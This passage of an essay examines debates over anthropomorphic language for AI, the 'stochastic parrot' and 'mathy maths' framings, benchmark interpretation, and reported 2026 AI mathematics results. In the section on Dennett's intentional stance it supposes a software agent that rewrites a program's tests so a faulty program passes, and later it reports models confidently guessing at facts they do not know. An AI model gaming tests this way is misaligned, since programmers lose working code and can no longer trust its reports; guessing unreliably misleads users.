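In Study 1, people did seem to prefer products described with wording about cognition. They chose them 56.5% of the time for their own use and 55% of the time for better output, both statistically significant results. In Study 2 the figures fell to 49.8% and 50.9%. The difference probably came from the products. The cognition wording in Study 1 described recommendation apps and personal assistants. In Study 2 the same products had wording about agency, and people again leaned towards the humanized versions for their own use, at 55%.

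Some products may be more sensitive to wording than others. In Study 1, 154 people saw a humanized description of re-Commender beside a plain description of a stockbroking app, and 114 of them (74%) said they would trust re-Commender more. When re-Commender had the plain description and the stockbroking app had the humanized one, 98 of 169 people (58%) still chose re-Commender. For the drones, people in Study 1 preferred the plain descriptions. But the researchers made many comparisons, and a few would be statistically significant by chance.

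Preference for either wording was linked to people's age, but not to their gender, education, socio-economic status or knowledge of computers. The link with age appeared only for people's own trust, in Study 2 and in the combined figures, and it followed no clear pattern. The 26 people aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred humanized descriptions, while the 37 people aged 66 and over strongly preferred plain ones. Inie and her colleagues declined to draw general conclusions from such small groups.

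Participants' comments suggest that plain wording can mislead people. An email assistant called Cameron was "powered by artificial intelligence" in its humanized pitch and by "automatic pattern matching" in its plain one. A participant who chose the plain version wrote that they would trust it with their data more than "any AI". Another favoured a plain description because the product did not use neural networks, when the researchers had only changed "neural networks" to "weighted networks". The word "AI" is a useful warning for people who are wary of the technology, and removing it can make them more trusting.

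The experiment measured only what people said they would trust after reading a few lines about products that didn't exist. Participants had to pick one product from each pair, and many distrusted both and picked the one that could do less damage, so their choices show which product they preferred but not how much they trusted either. The plain pitches still had some humanized wording, because the researchers removed only one kind from each. The driverless truck still "never gets tired or distracted" in its plain version, and Cameron keeps a human name. Participants didn't see any output, so the experiment can't show how people react to a fluent chatbot. It tested whole descriptions and didn't test the label "AI" or "mathy maths".

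In their 2026 article, Bender and Inie nevertheless state flatly that humanizing language promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance. They may be right about long exposure or particular products, but their own experiment gives little support to the general claim.

### Does the label change trust?

In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, Langer and colleagues' *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) varied the term for systems that make or support decisions. The term affected how people judged the systems, including how complex the systems seemed. According to Tech Monitor, participants in the second study rated "artificial intelligence" less trustworthy and less fair than the alternatives, and "statistical model" highest on both. The task a system performed affected people's judgments more than its name did.

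This finding complicates the argument that the label lends products credibility. But Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "machine learning" or "decision support systems", and both findings could be true. A councillor might buy a benefits system because "AI" sounds capable, and a claimant might still object to it because the label makes it seem unfair.

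Langer's team did their research before ChatGPT appeared, and the associations of "AI" may have changed since. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two newer preregistered studies in which people consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot". These studies compared different words, so they don't replicate the earlier result, but the more technical term again did better.

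None of these researchers tested "mathy maths", and Langer's team first published a year before Hanna came up with it. The high rating for "statistical model" is some evidence that mathematical names impress people, but a mocking one might not. To find out, someone could label the same benefits-scoring system "AI", "automation" or "mathy maths" and record how often people accept its wrong scores under each name.

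### Rewriting the sentence

For everyday writing, Bender and Inie recommend changing whole sentences. Their January 2026 article advises people to describe what they use a system to do, often naming its input and output. They prefer "good for" to "good at", which suggests that a model has skills. In June they published a guide, "How to talk about 'AI' without adding to the anthropomorphization", in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter. In a passage quoted by onfocus (2026), they reject names such as "tutor" and "co-creator" because these describe "what a developer might wish they could develop" and devalue the people who do such work.

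Bender and Inie also wrote an academic paper with Zukerman that sorts humanizing language into eight categories and suggests replacements. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, lists many of them, including these:

- "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT".
- "Who's right?" becomes "is the machine output correct?"
- "The model consumes data" becomes "data is used in setting model weights".

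The change usually improves the sentence about students, because "assisted" claims a benefit that the writer may not have checked. A writer who has checked can report that the students' marks went up. The change makes the sentence about data worse by Bender and Inie's standard. They object to humanizing language partly because it hides the people who build and use a system, but "data is used" hides them too. Writing "Engineers use data to set the model's weights" would mention the people who build it.

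Other replacements introduce new claims. For "AI agent", the usual term for software that carries out a task in many steps, the guide suggests "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", but "unverified" is inaccurate when someone has checked the agent's work. The academic paper changes "the model shows bias" to "the model reflects bias", which would be wrong for a model that exaggerated the bias in its training data. Glessmer also has doubts about "tool" and plans to say "AI products" as a reminder that companies sell them for profit.

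Bender and Inie hope that clearer wording will teach people how the systems work. They cite a 2025 article that found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it and more likely to see it as magical. But that finding is about knowledge of AI, not wording, and replacing "remembers" with "stores" teaches a reader very little about how an app works.

### When "goal" is the accurate word

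People who say that their car doesn't want to start don't believe that it has wishes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a stronger defence of using mental words for machines, beginning with his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems". A chess player could in principle predict a computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or by working through its program, but either would take far too long during a game. The player does better to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will protect its queen. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and thought it was justified for anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts.

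The same reasoning applies to software agents. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a faulty program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests. If the programmer describes the agent briefly as having the goal "to pass the tests, whether or not the program works", they can tell what to expect next time and may think to lock the test files. Saying that it "produces likely continuations of text" or that it "is mathy maths" doesn't help them do either.

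Ibrahim and Cheng accept much of this defence. They grant that human terms are a practical way to discuss complicated systems and to involve people without technical training, and that some humanizing may be unavoidable when developers train models on human writing. They also recommend a compromise from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed treating an LLM as playing a role. A researcher can then say a model is playing a deceitful character, and predict what it will do, without claiming that it intends to deceive.

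Dennett's defence covers only words that help people predict what a system will do. Deroy's *The Ethics of Terminology* (2023) critically examines the legal, psychological and other reasons for official phrases such as "trustworthy AI". Calling a system "reliable" would help people predict its behaviour just as well as calling it "trustworthy", without suggesting that it can keep a promise.

Bender and Inie's reply to the general defence is that metaphors are "helpful shortcuts" but also seductive, because they make people feel they have understood. They accept that technical descriptions mean little to most users, and think it is the job of journalists and researchers to find wording that is both clear and accurate. This is a good answer to a newspaper that calls a chatbot a friend, but it is less effective against the programmer, who is using "goal" to make a prediction that anyone can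 check.

The better reply to Dennett is that mental words sometimes lead people to predict the wrong thing. Ibrahim and Cheng describe 2024 work in which Tom McCoy and colleagues found that the errors of LLMs, including OpenAI's o1, depended on how probable the task and the example were. A person who knows how to do something doesn't usually fail because an example is uncommon, so "knows" would have led users of those models to expect too much. By Dennett's own test, a writer could keep "goal" for the agent that rewrites its tests and drop "knows" for a model that fails when the example is unusual.

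## Does "mathy maths" understate what AI systems can do?

"Mathy maths" is literally true of an LLM whether it produces nonsense or a correct proof, so the name doesn't help anyone guess which to expect.

### How an LLM chooses a word

Suppose an LLM is continuing the sentence "The cat sat on the" and has only three candidates: "mat", "sofa" and "moon". (Real models choose among many thousands of words and parts of words.) From the text so far, the model calculates a score for each candidate, say 2, 1 and 0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives roughly 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each of these by their total, 11.11. "Mat" gets a probability of about 0.67, "sofa" 0.24 and "moon" 0.09. The program usually picks a word at random according to these probabilities, which is the "stochastic" part of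 "stochastic parrot". It then adds the word to the sentence and repeats the calculation for the next one.

The scores depend on training. Developers first adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high scores to the words that people wrote next. They usually then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program grades the attempts, and further adjustments make the successful ones more likely.

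Suppose the three candidates are steps in a proof, and the third keeps leading to proofs that work. Reinforcement learning might raise its score from 0 to 3, which would change the probabilities to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The model now gives the highest probability to the step that works, rather than the one people would most often have written. The arithmetic is the same as before, so "mathy maths" describes the model equally well before and after this change.

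### The "only maths" argument

"Mathy maths" implies that AI can't reason only if maths can never amount to reasoning. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't leave anybody wet, but a computer that adds up a restaurant bill has actually added it up. Anyone who argues that AI can't reason because it is "only maths" has to show that a computer can only simulate reasoning, as it does a storm, and the joke includes no argument for that.

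In *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) considers the AI boom delusional, and he warmly endorsed a suggestion that people say "matrix manipulations" instead of "AI". But he also contrasted "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" with "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing and a Markov Model!?!" Kernel smoothing estimates a value by averaging nearby examples, and a Markov model predicts the next item in a sequence from the current state. DeLong's point is that if LLMs are doing something as simple as these old techniques, their results are all the more surprising.

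DeLong left the event frustrated because the speakers agreed on what AI was not but said very little about what it is. He wanted them to explain why people with good judgment in daily life believe they are about to build a digital god, and why others are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. He was criticizing a panel that included Hanna but not Bender, and he had not yet read their book.

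### Form and meaning

Bender's account of what LLMs are relies on a premise about language rather than maths. In Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender* (2024), she explained that languages are systems of signs, each with a form and a meaning. A language model represents only the forms. Such a model is useful for automatic transcription, where the software must choose the more plausible of two phrases that sound almost the same, such as "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach".

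Bender and Alexander Koller made this argument in a 2020 paper, "Climbing towards NLU". They defined meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system that learns from forms alone gets only one side of this relation and has no way to learn the other. Bender also compares this with how babies learn language, which requires interaction with people and not just hearing it on television or radio.

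Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with a thought experiment about a very clever octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the people in the other's place. It manages small talk well enough. But when a bear attacks that person and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

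In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to the text that language models produce. They wrote that this text isn't grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. People now disagree so much about what "stochastic parrot" means that Bender and Margaret Mitchell both wrote updates on it in 2026. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) went through the passage sentence by sentence and mostly defended it. He argued that a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left is more useful but still receives the answer as text. He found the claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, because companies across the industry adjust chatbots' text to suit an imagined reader, partly by having people rate answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer.

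The argument is strongest for a system that learns only from text. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data connected words to something else. Many models now also learn from images, and reinforcement learning can connect their output to results, such as whether a program ran. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment would be much better placed to learn meaning if it could try different uses of a stick and see which worked.

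Bender could reply, as Salvaggio does about the train, that a test result reaches the model as just another number. That may be a good answer to whether the model knows what its words mean. But the octopus story also suggests that a system without meaning will fail at new problems it can't handle with familiar phrases, which is a testable claim about ability.

### What test scores show

In a footnote to her 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender objects when researchers infer that an LLM has a general ability, such as reasoning, from its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). She considers this inference unsupported unless the researchers also have a theory of how the system does better than chance. If they have no such theory, she proposes another explanation, which is that the system is repeatedly producing likely next words and the people testing it are interpreting the result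 as reasoning.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell of the parrots paper) has similar worries. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she retold the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was tapping until he saw the questioner's face change. Mitchell also described an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers removed the diagrams, it could still answer, apparently because the wording of the questions gave away the answers.

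These examples support Bender's caution but not her demand for a theory. Pfungst had no theory of how a horse's brain works, but he thought of a shortcut Hans might be using and ran an experiment in which Hans couldn't use it. People likewise judged one another's reasoning long before anyone knew about neurons.

Bender also objects to testing LLMs because they are what Timnit Gebru calls "everything machines", and she told Carnegie Council that nobody can test how good a system is at everything. That is true, but researchers can still test a system on one thing. An unsolved problem in mathematics is a particularly good test because the model can't have memorised a published solution.

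### Adelstein's objections and Bender's replies

Matthew Adelstein argues more convincingly about what AI systems can do than he does in defence of the word "AI". In *"The AI Con" Con*, he compares reading Bender and Hanna's book to travelling back to 2020. He objects that their description of ChatGPT as "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete" considers only text prediction and ignores what models learn through reinforcement.

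Bender discusses reinforcement learning that uses people's ratings, but mainly as a labour issue. She told Carnegie Council about workers in Kenya who were poorly paid to look at awful material, and her encyclopedia article lists such ratings among the human work that companies hide. These are serious criticisms, but a model can still learn new abilities from badly paid work. Another kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the answers, matters most for the mathematics of 2026.

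Adelstein also argues against Bender and Hanna that if "only linking together word patterns" rules out intelligence, a similar description of neurons would rule it out in people. Human brains follow physical laws too, and people form concepts through associations between patterns of activity in their neurons. He makes this argument although he believes, as he says in a footnote, that people have immaterial souls.

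This is a good reply to "it's only maths", but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller. They said that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, not that a physical process can't produce understanding. Children learn to talk while handling objects and dealing with other people.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted a shorter version of the comparison in 2022: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender answers by questioning the metaphor of the brain as a computer. People have long compared the brain and nervous system to the technology of their day. Descartes used hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer a piano, and John Z. Young telephone wiring. Bender concludes that the computer metaphor's popularity is a fact about society and that nobody has to accept the metaphor. That history is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the latest comparison is wrong. Adelstein's argument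 also doesn't require the brain to be a computer. It only requires the brain to be a physical system made of parts that don't understand anything by themselves.

Bender gave a more direct reply in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities of human speech*. She agreed that people reuse other people's phrases, but said they do so because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate. In her view, anyone who equates a language model with a person by considering only the observable words devalues what it means to be human.

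Bender has also refused to have the argument. When the journalist Robert Wright asked how she knew that AI systems weren't conscious, given that nobody can be certain even about other people, she replied that she talks only to people who take her humanity as given. Adelstein, who recounts the exchange, found this bizarre. Bender and Hanna's book gives some context, since they argue there that science has a history of ranking people by intelligence and treating some groups as less than human. But Wright was asking what anyone can know about other minds, which people can discuss without doubting that Bender is human, and her refusal leaves his question about AI unanswered.

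Adelstein also thinks Bender and Hanna contradict themselves when they call AI useless and warn that it will replace writers. Both claims could be true, because an employer may accept worse work if it is cheaper. Bender reports that translators lost work after ChatGPT appeared, and that some of the work they are now offered is correcting machine translations, which pays less but isn't correspondingly easier.

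Adelstein's other objection is more successful. Bender and Hanna describe the fear of dangerous AI as a fear that machines will become "sentient". Adelstein replies that a system that carries out long plans could do great damage without being conscious. In Moon FM's notes for the episode of 3 August 2026, the hosts challenge claims of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness". They could be right about consciousness and still underestimate what these systems can do.

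### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bender quotes an 1843 letter in which Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing". Lovelace thought the machine could follow an analysis but couldn't anticipate mathematical truths. Bender presents this as an early warning against hype. It was a sensible description of Babbage's machine, but it is no longer true of computers in general.

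By July 2026 an AI model had solved a well-known Paul Erdős problem about distances between points by combining two areas of mathematics in a way people had hardly tried. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta she considered this creative. It also reminded her of a 1970s program that combined mathematical ideas and produced hundreds of results, nearly all of them junk, which a person then had to sort. She wanted to know how many wrong approaches the new model had tried and how it had identified the right one.

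On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version of its model Astra. The company said that nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least ten years, and that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. That number matters for estimating how often the model succeeds, but the ten successes are enough to show that it can solve problems of this kind.

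That month, Scientific American's "No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem" reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). Alpöge had guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

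The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed logical rules. Lean's community certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). The ELIZA effect may make a weak essay seem thoughtful, but it can't make Lean accept a false step. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone reading it or imagining a mind behind it.

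This refutes the idea that an LLM's ability is only an impression in its readers' minds, and the idea that a system that picks likely next words can only rearrange what people have already worked out. Bender could still correctly say that Claude produced the proof one piece of text at a time, but that description doesn't limit what the text can achieve.

The proof doesn't settle whether Claude understands what a prime number is. Philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is, even in people. Boston Review mentions two recent proposals. One is that understanding means reconstructing the plan behind a proof, and the other is that it means having the abilities needed to carry out the reasoning. Claude has a better claim to understanding under the second, because it is about what someone can do.

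Meaning also matters to the people who use such a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but it can't confirm that the statement correctly expresses Riemann's hypothesis. Someone who knows what the symbols mean has to check that. Understanding why the hypothesis is true is much harder when the proof has 17 million lines, or even 76,000, as in the version posted five days later.

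On Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, the mathematician Emily Riehl described an argument for throwing away AI proofs that are beyond human understanding and written only in ordinary language, and demanding formal ones instead. A formal proof can settle whether a theorem is true, but many mathematicians want more than that. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* quotes Bill Thurston's view that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote about 372 AI-generated papers that OpenAI had released in October. He expected that once mathematicians understood the ideas in the papers, they would find new uses for them, some practical.

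### What Bender and Hanna made of the mathematics

Moon FM's notes for *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* list several of these events under "Fresh AI Hell", the show's round-up of short news items. The items about mathematics mostly concern conduct and credit. The 10 August episode included *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, 2026), which reported mathematicians' complaints about the ten results. The 8 September episode covered a statement by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, which the notes describe as being about OpenAI "trying to take credit for his work".

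That dispute concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *No. 025*, Torres (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 software agents for 88 hours to produce a proof, checked in Lean, that solutions of a version of the equations can break down in finite time. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had proposed two days earlier that Buckmaster write up the result as sole author and leave out Alpöge, who worked for Anthropic. Bubeck had debated Bender in 2025, when she argued that LLMs do not really understand (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*).

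Buckmaster also asked whether researchers' private sessions with OpenAI's coding software had influenced its proof. Two other mathematicians, Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, believe that one of the August results drew on their conversations with ChatGPT. If a proof's central idea came from a user's unpublished work, the parrot label would fit the model better than it seemed to. Lean can't settle this because, as the mathematician Olga Holtz pointed out, it checks whether a proof is correct, not who deserves credit for it. But leaked conversations are unlikely to explain hundreds of papers on different problems.

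The show returned to the label on 2 November, when its news items included the economist Daron Acemoglu's rejection of the "stochastic parrots" framing. The latest episode listed on Moon FM is from 16 November, four days before the Riemann proof.

Some critics who share Bender and Hanna's concerns have moved away from arguing about whether the systems work. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) object both to using the parrot metaphor merely to deflate hype and to softening the criticism each time the models improve. They would rather ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". Unlike "souped-up autocomplete", that question doesn't require a low estimate of what the models can do.

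### Guessing

Bender's warnings about false output have held up better. In an older interview, getAbstract's *If It Sounds Like Sci-Fi, It Probably Is*, she called chatbots' fabrications "a fundamental design flaw", or else a mismatch between the technology and the task companies promote it for. She acknowledged that training with human feedback could remove some kinds of error.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess at facts they don't know. It reported in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%.

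These are percentages of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all the questions. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first would give 236 wrong answers and decline to answer the other 164 questions. At 4%, the second would give 16 wrong answers.

The high rates support Bender's advice not to trust an answer just because it is fluent. But the low rates are hard to explain if the flaw comes from the basic design, since these systems are all LLMs and their rates differ by a factor of almost fifteen. How a company builds and trains its model evidently affects the rate a great deal.

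Astra has the highest rate of the four, and an internal version of it produced OpenAI's ten results in August. A mathematician can use Lean to reject a model's wrong proofs, however many it produces, but someone who asks the same model for the date of a court case has to check the date elsewhere to find out whether the model guessed.
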